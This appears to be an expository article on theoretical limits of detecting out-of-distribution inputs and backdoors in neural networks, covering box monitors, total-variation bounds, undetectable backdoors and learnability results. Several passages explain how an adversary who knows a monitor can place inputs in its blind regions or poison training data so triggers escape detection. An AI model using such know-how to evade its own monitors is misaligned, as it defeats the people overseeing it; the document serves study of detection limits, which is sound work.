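# Theoretical limits on detecting out-of-distribution inputs and hidden model behaviours

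## Monitors, hidden behaviours and what an impossibility theorem says

A monitor, or detector, is a procedure that checks the inputs, internal activations or outputs of a machine-learning model and either raises an alarm or does not. Engineers want monitors in fields such as driving and aviation because a neural network does not reliably signal when an input is unfamiliar. A classifier assigns every input to one of the classes it learned. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) showed 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained only on handwritten digits. The network classified about 4,000 of them as digits with a stated probability of at least 0.95.

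A model's training examples come from some distribution, such as daytime photographs of one country's roads. Inputs from that distribution are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from any other are out-of-distribution (OOD). OOD detection is the task of flagging OOD inputs, such as a photograph taken in a snowstorm, without flagging ID inputs.

A different problem arises when the inputs look ordinary but the model has a hidden behaviour. Someone who controlled the training or supplied the finished model may have planted a backdoor, a change that alters the model's behaviour on special inputs, called triggers, and leaves its ordinary behaviour intact. For example, a road-sign classifier might read every sign in its test set correctly but mistake a stop sign for a speed limit whenever the sign carries a small yellow square. A stop sign with the square is a trigger, and an accuracy test on ordinary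 signs will not reveal the backdoor. A defender can examine the model before use or try to recognise triggers as they arrive. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone alters, usually slightly, to make a model err. They differ from backdoors because they can exploit weaknesses that nobody planted.

Detectors make two kinds of error. A false alarm is flagging an ID input, and a miss is failing to flag an OOD input or a trigger. A detector can avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing, or all misses by flagging every input, so a useful theorem about detection has to address both error rates together.

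Neither error is the same as a mistake by the model. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) separates three checks for runway detection: whether the operating conditions are the intended ones, whether the input resembles the training data, and whether the model is likely to fail on it. The paper treats OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for model errors, because a model can handle some OOD inputs well and fail on some ID ones. A proof that no detector can recognise OOD inputs would therefore not rule out a detector that recognises the inputs on which the model errs.

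### The box monitor

*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) describes a monitor simple enough to work through by hand. The monitor checks new states against an abstraction, a simplified summary of the states seen in training. The states are activations, the numbers that a layer's neurons output for a given input. A layer with *d* neurons turns each input into a list of *d* numbers, or a point in *d*-dimensional space. The method assumes that, in layers close to the output, inputs of the same class produce similar points and inputs of different classes produce different ones.

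The builder starts with a trained network and labelled training data. For each class, the builder runs the network on the training inputs, keeps those it classified correctly, and records their activations at the chosen layer. A clustering algorithm can then divide these points into groups. The builder encloses each group in the tightest possible box, which spans, for every neuron, the interval from the smallest recorded value to the largest. During use, the network predicts a class for a new input, and the monitor checks whether any of that class's boxes contains the input's activations. If at least one does, the monitor accepts the prediction. Otherwise, it raises an alarm. Each box requires storing only 2*d numbers, regardless of the amount of training data.

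If a layer has two neurons and the training inputs for one class gave the activations (0.2, 0.9), (0.4, 0.65) and (0.6, 0.4), the box covers the range of each neuron, [0.2, 0.6] by [0.4, 0.9]. A new input with activations (0.7, 0.5) raises an alarm because 0.7 is above 0.6. An input with activations (0.6, 0.9) raises no alarm because both values are within range. However, this second input is about 0.32 from the nearest training point, while the first is only about 0.14 from one. In training, high values of one neuron went with low values of the other, and the box doesn't capture that relation because it is built from each neuron's range separately.

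Henzinger and colleagues state that the monitor never raises an alarm on an input used to build it. They also define a converged abstraction as one that no further input from a known class would enlarge, and show that when a monitor with such an abstraction raises an alarm, the input does not belong to the predicted class. A finite sample alone cannot confirm convergence. These guarantees limit false alarms but not misses, since an input of an unknown class can also land inside the box, where the monitor raises no alarm.

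The uncovered space grows quickly with the number of neurons. *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2022) studies the corners of such boxes, the small regions where every neuron is close to one end of its range. It calls a corner unsupported if no training point lies in it. In the example above, the corners at (0.2, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.4) are supported and the other two are not. A box in *d* dimensions has 2<sup>*d*</sup> corners. A layer of 40 neurons, the size of one that Henzinger and colleagues monitored, therefore has more than a trillion corners, and the 60,000 training images of the digit benchmark could occupy at most 60,000 of them. The monitor accepts all the corners even though nearly all of them contain no training data, but this count does not show that real inputs reach the empty ones.

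### Other summaries of the same data

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a forerunner of the box monitor that keeps a cruder record. It stores only whether each neuron is on or off, and raises an alarm when a pattern did not occur in training. To reduce false alarms, it also accepts patterns that differ from a stored one in a few neurons. The paper notes that any such monitor rejects nearly everything new if its summary is too fine and accepts nearly everything if it is too coarse.

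With these three training points, the verdict depends on how the monitor summarises them. If each neuron counts as on when it exceeds its average training value (0.4 and 0.65), the stored patterns are off-on, off-off and on-off. The point (0.7, 0.5) then passes and (0.6, 0.9) raises an alarm, the reverse of the box's verdicts. If the training points are instead clustered, with (0.2, 0.9) in one group and the other two in another, each group has its own box and (0.6, 0.9) falls outside both. That point also falls outside an octagon, which is a box with added limits on the sums and differences of pairs of neuron values, because its sum is 1.5 and the training sums run from 1.0 to 1.1.

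| Summary of the training points | (0.7, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| One box | alarm | silent |
| One box, enlarged by half | silent | silent |
| Two boxes | alarm | alarm |
| Octagon | alarm | alarm |
| On-off patterns | silent | alarm |
| On-off patterns, one mismatch allowed | silent | silent |

No row is correct in itself, because the three points do not determine which new inputs belong to the class. A tighter summary can also reject inputs very close to the original points. In the two-box version, the box around (0.2, 0.9) is a single point, so it rejects (0.21, 0.9).

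A later paper, *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020), widens the box to include the most extreme activations that a small change to any training input, up to a chosen distance, could cause. An alarm then proves that no training input lies within that distance of the new input, which is also a guarantee about false alarms. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) adds boxes built from misclassified training inputs. Its monitor returns "uncertainty" when a new point falls into boxes of both kinds.

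*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score, such as the number of neurons outside their range or the total distance by which they fall outside it. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Most OOD detectors work this way, and raising the threshold gives fewer false alarms but more misses. In the single-box example, (0.7, 0.5) has one neuron outside its range, by a distance of 0.1, while (0.6, 0.9) scores zero on both measures. The training points also score zero, so no threshold can flag (0.6, 0.9) without flagging them too.

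Box monitors can also support a safety proof. As Cheng and colleagues explain, an engineer can prove that the later layers of a network produce no unsafe output for any activations inside the box, then use the monitor to check during operation that the activations stay there. An empty corner does no harm in this use, because the proof covers (0.6, 0.9) whether or not training data lie nearby. The monitor checks only that the proof's premise holds, so it does not need to determine whether an input is familiar. How well box monitors detect unfamiliar inputs in practice has to be tested by experiment.

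### Terms from learning theory, statistics and cryptography

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, defines precisely what it means to learn from examples. A learner receives *m* examples drawn from an unknown distribution and labelled by some rule in a given class, then outputs a rule of its own. The class is PAC-learnable if, for every ε and δ above zero, a large enough *m* ensures with probability at least 1 − δ that the learner's rule errs on at most a fraction ε of new examples from the same distribution. This *m* depends on ε and δ but must work for every distribution and every labelling rule in the class.

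Suppose a monitor tracks a single number, records the highest of *m* independent ID readings, and raises an alarm at anything higher. The probability that more than 5% of future ID readings will cause a false alarm is at most 0.95<sup>*m*</sup>, which falls below 5% at *m* = 59. Applying the same argument to each face of a box with *d* neurons shows that (2*d*/ε) ln(2*d*/δ) independent ID inputs are enough to keep the false alarm rate at or below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the network did not train on those inputs. For 40 neurons and the same 5% levels, that is about 11,800 inputs. The calculation uses no information about OOD inputs, so it bounds false alarms but not misses.

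Learnability is uniform when one sample size is enough for every case, as in PAC learning, and non-uniform when the size needed may depend on the case. A learner with only a non-uniform guarantee may eventually succeed in each case even though no one can say beforehand how many examples it will need.

The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension measures the capacity of a class of rules as the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, suppose each rule labels the points inside some interval "familiar" and all others "unfamiliar". Intervals can produce all four labellings of two points on a line. With three points, no interval includes the outer two and excludes the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2. Boxes in *d* dimensions have VC dimension 2*d*, so boxes over 40 neurons have VC dimension 80. In ordinary two-class learning, a class is PAC-learnable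 exactly when its VC dimension is finite. This equivalence assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, which is not assumed in OOD detection.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for disjoint ones. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time are 0.1 apart. For any test that tries to tell two distributions apart, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate add up to at least 1 minus the distance. If an observer treats the fair coin as normal and raises an alarm whenever a single toss lands heads, the false-alarm rate is 0.5 and the miss rate is 0.4. Their sum is 0.9, the lowest that any rule can reach from one toss.

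Cryptographers also consider how long a test takes. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size *n*. For a secret key of *n* = 128 bits, an algorithm that takes *n*<sup>3</sup> steps needs about two million, while trying every key takes 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>. A test's advantage is the difference between the probability that it flags an altered model and the probability that it flags an honest one. A test that flags 51% of altered models and 50% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.01. An advantage is negligible if, as *n* grows, it eventually falls below 1/*n*<sup>*c*</sup> for every constant *c*. For example, the chance of guessing the key on the first attempt, 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, is negligible, but 1/*n*<sup>10</sup> is not.

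A detector with black-box access can use only a model's inputs and outputs, like a customer who sends photographs to an online service and receives labels. White-box access covers the full description of the model, including all its weights, as when a company downloads a model and runs it itself. The box monitor needs a level of access between these two because it reads the activations of chosen layers, so Henzinger and colleagues describe their method as not "black-box ready".

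### Four questions to ask of an impossibility theorem

An impossibility theorem about detection proves that no detector of a given kind can achieve a given level of performance in a given setting. How much it rules out depends on which cases the detector must handle, what it can observe, how much data and computation it has, and who chooses the hard case.

Each case is a pair of ID and OOD distributions, and the domain space is the set of cases a detector must handle. A very large domain space makes an impossibility result easier to prove but less informative about any one application. The claim that every detector fails on some case is also weaker than the claim that all detectors fail on the same case. For example, one detector may recognise snow and another fog, even if no single detector recognises every departure from clear weather. Some proofs depend on the supports of the distributions,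 the regions in which they can produce inputs. When the ID and OOD supports overlap, an input in the shared region may have come from either distribution.

A detector may have access to more than the model's weights or activations. It may have examples of out-of-distribution inputs or only in-distribution data, a trusted copy of the model for comparison, or knowledge of how the training went. Each kind of access can make an impossible task feasible, so a theorem about black-box tests does not automatically apply to a defender who can read the weights.

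Data and computation are separate resources, and some theorems restrict only one of them. A learner may have too few examples even with unlimited computing power, and an inspector with all the relevant data may be unable to process it in a realistic time. An impossibility result that allows detectors any amount of computation is stronger than one that holds only for polynomial-time detectors.

It also matters greatly whether the hard case arises naturally or comes from an adversary who knows the detector, because natural conditions such as fog do not adapt to a car's monitor. If unfamiliar inputs land in the empty corner at (0.6, 0.9) once in a million times, the monitor's owner may accept the risk. But an adversary who knows the box can search for an input that lands there every time, although the network's earlier layers may make one hard to find. An adversary can also act before the monitor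 is built, by slipping triggers with false labels into the training data. If the network learns those labels and the defender builds a box monitor from the same data, the monitor will count the triggers as correctly classified. It will then miss them, because it is guaranteed never to raise an alarm at an input used to build it.

### Limits on information and limits on computation

A detector faces an information limit when its input does not determine the correct answer. If a familiar photograph and an unfamiliar one both produce the activations (0.4, 0.65), a monitor that sees only those activations must classify them the same way, and a faster computer will not help. Too little data can also create this limit, since two different worlds may produce the same training sample. A backdoor is statistically undetectable when the distributions of altered and honest models are so close in total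 variation distance that no test, however long it runs, can distinguish them well. The defender can overcome an information limit only by changing the setting, for instance by watching another layer, collecting examples of the missing kind or narrowing the domain space.

A limit is computational when the detector's input contains the answer but no feasible procedure can extract it. The standard example is a pseudorandom generator, a basic cryptographic tool that expands a secret of, say, 128 random bits into a string of a million bits. It can produce at most 2<sup>128</sup> of the 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible strings, so the total variation distance between its output and truly random bits is almost 1. A tester with unlimited time could try every secret and would almost never be wrong. If the generator is secure, however, every polynomial-time test has only a negligible advantage over guessing.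 Computationally undetectable backdoors are hidden in the same sense. No polynomial-time test can distinguish the altered model from an honestly trained one with more than negligible advantage, although a tester with unlimited time might easily tell them apart.

Limits on information can be proved from the stated setting alone, while cryptographic limits on computation also assume that particular problems are hard. Researchers have long tested these assumptions but have not proved them, and nobody has proved even that a secure pseudorandom generator exists. A new algorithm could therefore overturn a cryptographic limit even if the detector's input stayed the same, but no algorithm could tell apart the two photographs that arrive as the same pair of numbers.

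## Why no detector works against every unseen distribution

### The limit when both distributions are known

Let P be the ID distribution, Q an OOD distribution and A the set of inputs at which a detector raises an alarm. The false-alarm rate is P(A), the probability that an ID input falls in A, and the miss rate is 1 − Q(A). Their sum is

P(A) + 1 − Q(A) = 1 − [Q(A) − P(A)].

The difference in square brackets cannot exceed the total variation distance TV(P, Q), the largest such gap for any event. This gives the bound stated in the previous section:

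false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q).

Suppose the distance is 0.3 and the false-alarm rate is 5%. The miss rate is then at least 1 − 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.65, so no detector can catch more than 35% of the OOD inputs. For some pairs of distributions, a detector can reach this limit exactly. If fog appears in 5% of the training photographs and 35% of the new ones, and the photographs are otherwise alike, a detector that flags fog has a 5% false-alarm rate and catches 35% of the new photographs. A more powerful detector could not do better, because nothing in a foggy photograph shows which collection it came from.

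A detector can learn more from several inputs from the same source than from one. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) extends the bound to samples of *N* inputs and shows that the distance grows at most *N*-fold. For the fair coin and the 60% coin, a hundred tosses raise the distance from 0.1 to about 0.69. This helps a defender who can examine a whole batch, but a car's monitor has to judge each photograph as it arrives.

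### Alternatives built around a given detector

A designer has to know Q to build a detector that reaches the bound. A detector chosen without that knowledge can do far worse, even when P and Q hardly overlap.

Any detector with a 5% false-alarm rate accepts a region that holds 95% of the ID probability. If P is continuous, we can divide this region into 1,000 pieces that each have probability 0.00095. Let Q be the distribution we get by drawing inputs from P and keeping only those that fall in one chosen piece. The detector misses every input from Q, even though the distance between P and Q is 0.99905. A detector that flagged only this piece would catch every input from Q with a false-alarm rate of 0.095%, but it would miss the distributions built the same way on the other 999 pieces. So every detector has some alternative that it always misses, although no single alternative here is missed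 by all detectors.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, consider detectors that know P exactly and reduce each input to a score. They prove that, unless the score essentially determines the input, some Q different from P produces exactly the same distribution of scores. The detector then flags the same fraction of inputs from Q as from P at every threshold, so changing the threshold cannot make it better than guessing.

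One example uses a standard normal distribution P in the plane, whose density at a point depends only on the point's distance from the centre. Each point is moved onto the diagonal line where the two coordinates are equal, keeping its distance from the centre. The new points have the same distribution of densities under P as the old ones, so a detector that scores inputs by that density cannot separate them. But P produces a point on the line with probability zero, so the total variation distance between the old and new distributions is 1. Checking whether the coordinates are equal would catch every new point.

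Whether such alternatives count as OOD is debatable. If P covers photographs of a whole country's roads, restricting it to one piece might leave only photographs of a single street in clear weather. Each of these photographs is ordinary, and a monitor that accepts it has arguably made no mistake. Only the collection is unusual, as when a camera freezes and sends the same familiar frame for an hour. A monitor that judges each frame separately cannot detect that fault.

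Zhang and colleagues conclude from their theorem that anyone who defines an OOD detection task must specify which OOD distributions matter. They find it plausible that the relevant ones often have supports disjoint from P's, since a distribution over pictures of animals and vehicles would presumably never produce a house number. They acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption. If it holds, a detector that knew the support of P exactly could flag everything outside it and make no errors.

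However, a detector built from finite data has only an estimate of the support. If ID inputs never land in the box monitor's empty corner at (0.6, 0.9), a distribution concentrated there is OOD by any reasonable definition, and the monitor misses all of it.

### Detecting a backdoor from the training data

Pichler and colleagues apply a similar argument to backdoors. In their setting, an attacker may replace a fraction γ of *N* training examples with examples from a backdoor distribution, and a detector must decide whether this has happened. The detector has the full training set and knows the clean distribution exactly. A real defender may have only the trained model and some clean examples, but the detector could train the same model and generate clean examples itself, so if detection is impossible for the detector, it is also impossible for the real defender.

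Pichler and colleagues prove a no-free-lunch theorem for backdoor detection. The detector has to handle every pair of clean and backdoor distributions whose distance is at least 1 − β, where β is a small positive number. If the number of possible examples, which they call the alphabet size, is infinite, then for every detector some pair brings the error rate as close as we like to one half, the error rate of a coin toss.

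The proof starts with *K* equally likely clean examples. The attacker makes a random list of *M* of them, with *M* at most β*K*, and draws the backdoor examples only from that list. The clean and backdoor distributions are then at least 1 − β apart. But if *N* is much smaller than the square root of *M*, the attacker will probably not draw any entry twice. As long as no entry repeats, the training set has the same distribution as one made of clean examples. The detector therefore does little better than chance on average over all lists, so it must do that poorly on at least one list.

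With *K* = 10<sup>12</sup>, β = 0.001 and *N* = 1,000, the list has a billion entries, and a detector that doesn't know the list has an error rate of at least 0.4995 on some list. If the attacker replaces the entire training set, a detector that knows the list can reach an error rate of 0.0005 with a single example.

The hard case in this proof is an odd kind of backdoor whose examples are ordinary clean ones, so training on them need not plant any trigger. To show that an effective attack can also escape detection, Pichler and colleagues construct one for points in two classes. Their detector projects each point onto a fixed direction, adjusts for its label and tests whether the results have the expected distribution. An attacker who knows the direction can shift points and reverse their labels without changing that distribution. The attacker replaced training points at a rate of 50% in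 a set of 150, which changed the classifier's decision boundary, but the test did not detect the attack (p = 0.24). The demonstration uses one simple detector and a very large amount of tampering, so it illustrates the theorem but does not show how common such attacks are.

For a finite alphabet, the theorem gives a minimum number of training examples. At β = 0.001 and a 10% error rate, Pichler and colleagues calculate at least 10<sup>942</sup> examples for greyscale images of digits, 10<sup>5</sup> for a table of heart-disease records and about 10 for the Iris table of flower measurements. The figure for digits assumes a clean distribution in which every possible array of pixels is equally likely, which would look like static. Real images are much less varied, but the argument applies to any clean distribution that rarely produces the same example twice, including that of photographs.

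The paper also proves an achievability result for small alphabets. The detector counts how often each possible example occurs in the training set and raises an alarm if these frequencies are too far from the clean probabilities. It achieves an error rate α whenever

α > 2*K* exp(−2*N*γ<sup>2</sup>(1 − β)<sup>2</sup>/*K*<sup>2</sup>),

where *K* is again the alphabet size. With ten possible examples, a tenth of the data replaced and β = 0.001, about 30,000 training examples are enough for a 5% error rate. For the Iris table, which has more than two million possible entries, the same formula asks for over 10<sup>15</sup> examples to reach 10%. The minimum of about 10 therefore means only that the theorem does not rule out detection there.

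Pichler and colleagues conclude that a backdoor detector must make assumptions about the data or the attack. They note that this is compatible with the success of existing detectors against particular attacks. They also prove that if OOD detection were PAC-learnable in their setting, a defender with enough clean data could do almost as well without knowing the attack as with knowing it.

### What the features discard

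Most monitors examine features of an input, such as a layer's activations, instead of the input itself. Let *f* be the map from inputs to features. Each alarm region in the feature space corresponds to a set of inputs, namely those that *f* sends into the region. A monitor that reads features can thus choose only from some of the alarm regions open to a monitor that reads inputs. The largest gap in probability over a smaller collection of regions cannot be larger, so

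TV(*f*(P), *f*(Q)) ≤ TV(P, Q),

where *f*(P) and *f*(Q) are the distributions of the features. This is a case of the data-processing inequality.

For example, suppose one of two neurons is high and the other is low under P, with both orders equally likely, while under Q the neurons are either both high or both low, also with equal probability. The distance between P and Q is 1, and a monitor that reads both neurons can separate them perfectly. The first neuron alone is high half the time under either distribution, so the distance between its distributions under P and Q is 0. No later processing of that neuron's value can restore the difference.

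The inequality compares the best possible detectors, so it does not imply that engineers should monitor raw inputs. A detector that has to learn from data may do better with a summary that takes few values, if the summary preserves the differences that matter. For example, counting how often each value occurs is practical when there are ten possible values but not when each value is a whole image.

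In *Removable Defects*, Qian (2026) studies a system and a detector that use the same restricted set of features. The system, an agent, gains *g* by acting on a safe task, loses *L* by acting on a fatal one, and loses *p* by handing any task to someone else. The detector decides whether the agent acts. If safe and fatal tasks look the same in these features, the detector lets the agent act on equal fractions of both. In general, the two fractions differ by at most the total variation distance between the feature distributions of safe and fatal tasks, which is the bound from the start of this section applied to the features.

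Qian then considers the worst-case value of such a detector when up to a fraction ε of the tasks may be fatal. If safe and fatal tasks look the same and *L* is at least [(1 − ε)*g* + *p*]/ε, the detector is worth nothing, because the agent would do just as well by handing over every task. With *g* = *p* = 1 and ε = 0.01, this happens once the loss from a fatal error reaches 199 times the gain from a safe task. Knowing how many tasks are fatal does not help, because the agent still cannot tell which ones they are. In the same example, a perfect detector with an unrestricted view would be worth 1.98 per task.

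Qian acknowledges that the proofs are elementary, and the paper reports no experiment. The result concerns worst-case guarantees, but Qian cites earlier evidence that a detector which shares the main model's features can outperform an independent one on average.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, give a reason why training might remove the information that an OOD detector needs. A network trained only on X-rays to distinguish diseases can do so without recording that its input is an X-ray. The paper divides each input into class features, which matter for the label, and domain features, which show what kind of image it is, and assumes that the two are independent. It considers an ideal representation that keeps everything needed to predict the label and as little else as possible. Yang and colleagues prove that, if all training data come from one domain, this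 representation has zero mutual information with the domain features, meaning that it reveals nothing about them.

Real networks do not compress their inputs this completely, as the paper acknowledges. Mutual information also depends on the distribution of inputs used to calculate it, so a value of zero on X-rays does not by itself determine how a network will respond to a photograph of a house number. The claim about OOD inputs therefore needs experimental support.

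The researchers fine-tuned a network on images of colon tissue and set each detector to accept 95% of in-distribution images. A detector based on the network's confidence missed, on average, 53.0% of images from eight unrelated collections, including 38.2% of handwritten digits. A second detector compared images using DINOv2, a network pre-trained on a wide range of pictures. It missed almost none of the unrelated images, but it missed 67.4% of images from tissue classes that the researchers had left out of training. They therefore recommend using DINOv2 to reject images from other domains and the fine-tuned network to look for unfamiliar classes.

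A third detector, which measured how far the fine-tuned network's activations lay from those of the training classes, caught 87.5% of the unrelated images with 5% false alarms. The total variation distance in the network's activations must therefore have been at least about 0.8, so the results do not show a complete collapse. The confidence detector left much of the information that the network had kept unused. Yang and colleagues also say that their experiments do not measure mutual information directly.

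### Why a perfect density model is not enough

A popular approach to OOD detection is to estimate the density of the training distribution and flag inputs where it is low. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that this can fail even if the estimate is perfect, because density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data.

Suppose X is a standard normal variable. Its density is about 0.4 at 0 and 6 × 10<sup>−9</sup> at 6, so a detector that flags low-density inputs rates 6 as far more anomalous. Suppose we then replace each value *x* with *u* = Φ(*x*), the probability that X is at most *x*, so that 0 becomes 0.5 and 6 becomes about 0.999999999. This map is invertible, so *u* contains the same information as *x*. But changing coordinates divides the density at each point by the slope of the map, and the slope of Φ at *x* is the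 original density at *x*. The new density is therefore 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, and the detector gives the points that were 0 and 6 the same score.

Le Lan and Dinh propose that, with unlimited data and model capacity, a detector's classification of a point should not change under any continuous invertible change of coordinates. Density detectors violate this principle. For a strictly positive density on a convex region, a suitable change of coordinates can give the points almost any continuous positive pattern of densities. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. So knowing that the data follow, say, a standard normal distribution in the chosen coordinates is not enough to identify anomalies.

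Useful coordinates are arguably not arbitrary. Φ is a poor choice for finding extreme readings, because it squeezes all values above 6 into an interval about one billionth wide. Engineers usually choose scales on which equal steps represent equal physical differences, such as degrees or metres. Changing the scale also doesn't change the probability of a reading above 6, so anyone who already regards large readings as suspicious can still flag them.

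This reply works when there is a good reason for the scale, but two sensible scales can rank the same inputs differently. Suppose the logarithm of a scene's brightness has a standard normal distribution. On the logarithmic scale, the density is 0.40 at a brightness of 1 and 0.24 at a brightness of 0.37. On the ordinary scale, the order reverses, with a density of 0.40 at 1 and 0.66 at 0.37. Le Lan and Dinh also point out that camera settings and image processing change the coordinates of pictures in ways that nobody chose with anomalies in mind.

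One suggestion is to divide the density of normal data by a background density, which is an explicit guess about where anomalies occur. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Flagging low density is the special case in which the background is uniform in the current coordinates. Choosing coordinates for a density detector therefore amounts to guessing Q, the distribution of anomalies.

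Some deep generative models, which learn a distribution from examples, assign higher densities to handwritten digits than to the pictures of clothing they were trained on. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, suggest that typical inputs may not have the highest density. For example, if a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but nearly every actual sequence has about 75 heads. On this view, a detector should flag inputs with unusually high density as well as those with low density.

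Zhang and colleagues think that errors in the models are a more plausible cause. They imagine a true distribution spread evenly over a million images and a model that wrongly moves 1% of the probability to 10,000 others. Each wrong image then has a slightly higher probability than each correct one. The model still generates correct images 99% of the time, and its average log-probability on them falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8255, so ordinary measures of quality would barely change. The example shows that a small error is enough to cause the failure, but it doesn't show that real models make this error.

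Zhang and colleagues also answer Le Lan and Dinh by pointing out that an input outside the support of P has zero density and stays outside the support under any invertible change of coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh respond that adding slight Gaussian noise to images gives every possible image a positive density, so the supports are no longer disjoint. This overlap rules out perfect detection, but very slight noise need not reduce the total variation distance between P and Q much below 1, so the best detector's error rate could still be tiny. That detector would have to know Q, or assume something about it, to decide which low densities to flag.

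## When out-of-distribution detection cannot be learned

Every fixed detector misses some distributions, but a learner builds a new detector for each training set, so it might adapt to the data. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether any learner can succeed at OOD detection in the PAC sense. Their journal paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), extends the analysis to detectors that rank inputs by a score.

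### What the learner has to achieve

The learner receives *n* labelled examples from the ID distribution P and no OOD examples. During testing, each input comes from an OOD distribution Q with probability π and from P otherwise. The learner knows neither Q nor π. It must choose a detector from a fixed class, such as all the functions that a network of a given size can compute. The detector gives each input an ID label or the label "OOD".

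The risk of a detector is its expected loss on test inputs. If there is only one ID class and every error costs 1, then

risk = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × miss rate.

The examples below all use this simple case. The ID risk is then the false-alarm rate, and the OOD risk is the miss rate.

OOD detection is learnable under risk if some learner's expected risk exceeds the lowest risk in the class by at most ε(*n*), which shrinks to zero as *n* grows. The same ε(*n*) must hold for every P, Q and π in the domain space, so the guarantee is uniform. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several negative results become positive under a non-uniform guarantee.

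Learnability is defined relative to the best detector in the class, so a problem can be learnable even if no detector in the class works well. For example, a class whose only detector never flags an input is learnable, although that detector misses every OOD input.

The usual measure for detectors that return a score is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. Ties count as half. A score that separates ID from OOD inputs perfectly has an AUC of 1, and an uninformative score has an AUC of 0.5. The AUC does not depend on the alarm threshold or π. Learnability under AUC means that the learner's expected AUC approaches the highest in its class, again at one rate for the whole domain space.

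### The linear condition

For a fixed detector, the graph of risk against π is a straight line from the false-alarm rate at π = 0 to the miss rate at π = 1. The training data contain no OOD inputs, so their distribution is the same for every π, and the learner's expected risk is also a straight line. A learner that comes arbitrarily close to the lowest possible risk at every π can therefore exist only if the graph of the lowest risk is straight too. This gives what Fang and colleagues call the linear condition:

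best risk at share π = (1 − π) × best ID risk + π × best OOD risk.

The best ID risk is the lowest that any detector in the class achieves on ID inputs alone, and the best OOD risk is the lowest on OOD inputs alone. The left side can never be smaller than the right, because it uses one detector for both kinds of input, while the right side allows a different detector for each. The two sides are equal only if, for any margin, however small, a single detector in the class comes within that margin of both best risks.

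The condition fails when there is only one possible input and both P and Q always produce it. Suppose the class contains one detector that always answers "ID" and another that always answers "OOD". The first has an ID risk of 0 and the second has an OOD risk of 0, so the weighted sum is 0 for every π. But at π = 0.5 each detector is wrong half the time, so the lowest overall risk is 0.5.

The training data consist of the same input repeated *n* times, whatever the value of π. If the learner always answers "ID", its risk at π = 0.9 is 0.9. Always answering "OOD" would have a risk of 0.1, so the learner's excess risk is 0.8. A learner that answers at random, choosing "ID" with probability *q*, has an excess risk of 0.8*q* at π = 0.9 and 0.8(1 − *q*) at π = 0.1. At least one of these is 0.4 or more, however large *n* is.

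No detector could tell ID from OOD inputs here, so the learner has not overlooked any evidence. Only someone who knows π could do better. The same is true when the evidence is partial, as in the earlier example, where fog appears in 5% of the ID photographs and 35% of the OOD ones.

| Detector | Risk at π = 0.1 | Risk at π = 0.5 | Risk at π = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never raises an alarm | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
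| Flags fog | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Flags everything | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Never raising an alarm is best when π is below 12.5%, and flagging everything is best when π is above about 59%. A learner cannot choose correctly from in-distribution data alone, even if it knows both P and Q. An engineer who instead limits false alarms to 5% can flag fog whatever the value of π.

When the domain space contains a single pair P and Q with every possible share, Fang and colleagues prove that the linear condition is sufficient as well as necessary. The learner in their proof ignores its training data. For each *n*, it returns a detector chosen in advance whose ID and OOD risks are both within 2/*n* of the best. The definition allows this because the learner's design may depend on the domain space. Learnability for a single pair therefore means that a suitable detector exists, but a designer who doesn't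 know Q may have no way to find it.

### Impossibility over all distributions

Fang and colleagues prove the broadest impossibility theorem, which covers the domain space of all distributions. OOD detection is not learnable under risk in this space if the class contains two detectors that disagree about whether some input is OOD. The proof places all the probability of both P and Q on that input, so one detector has an ID risk of 0 and the other has an OOD risk of 0, as in the one-input example.

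The theorem applies to classes of any VC dimension, even a class with only two detectors. In ordinary supervised learning, a finite VC dimension is enough for a class to be learnable. If the learner had labelled examples from the test mixture, fewer than 900 would be enough to choose between two detectors and come within 0.1 of the best risk with 95% probability. The learner could use those examples to estimate roughly how common OOD inputs are, which it cannot do from ID examples alone.

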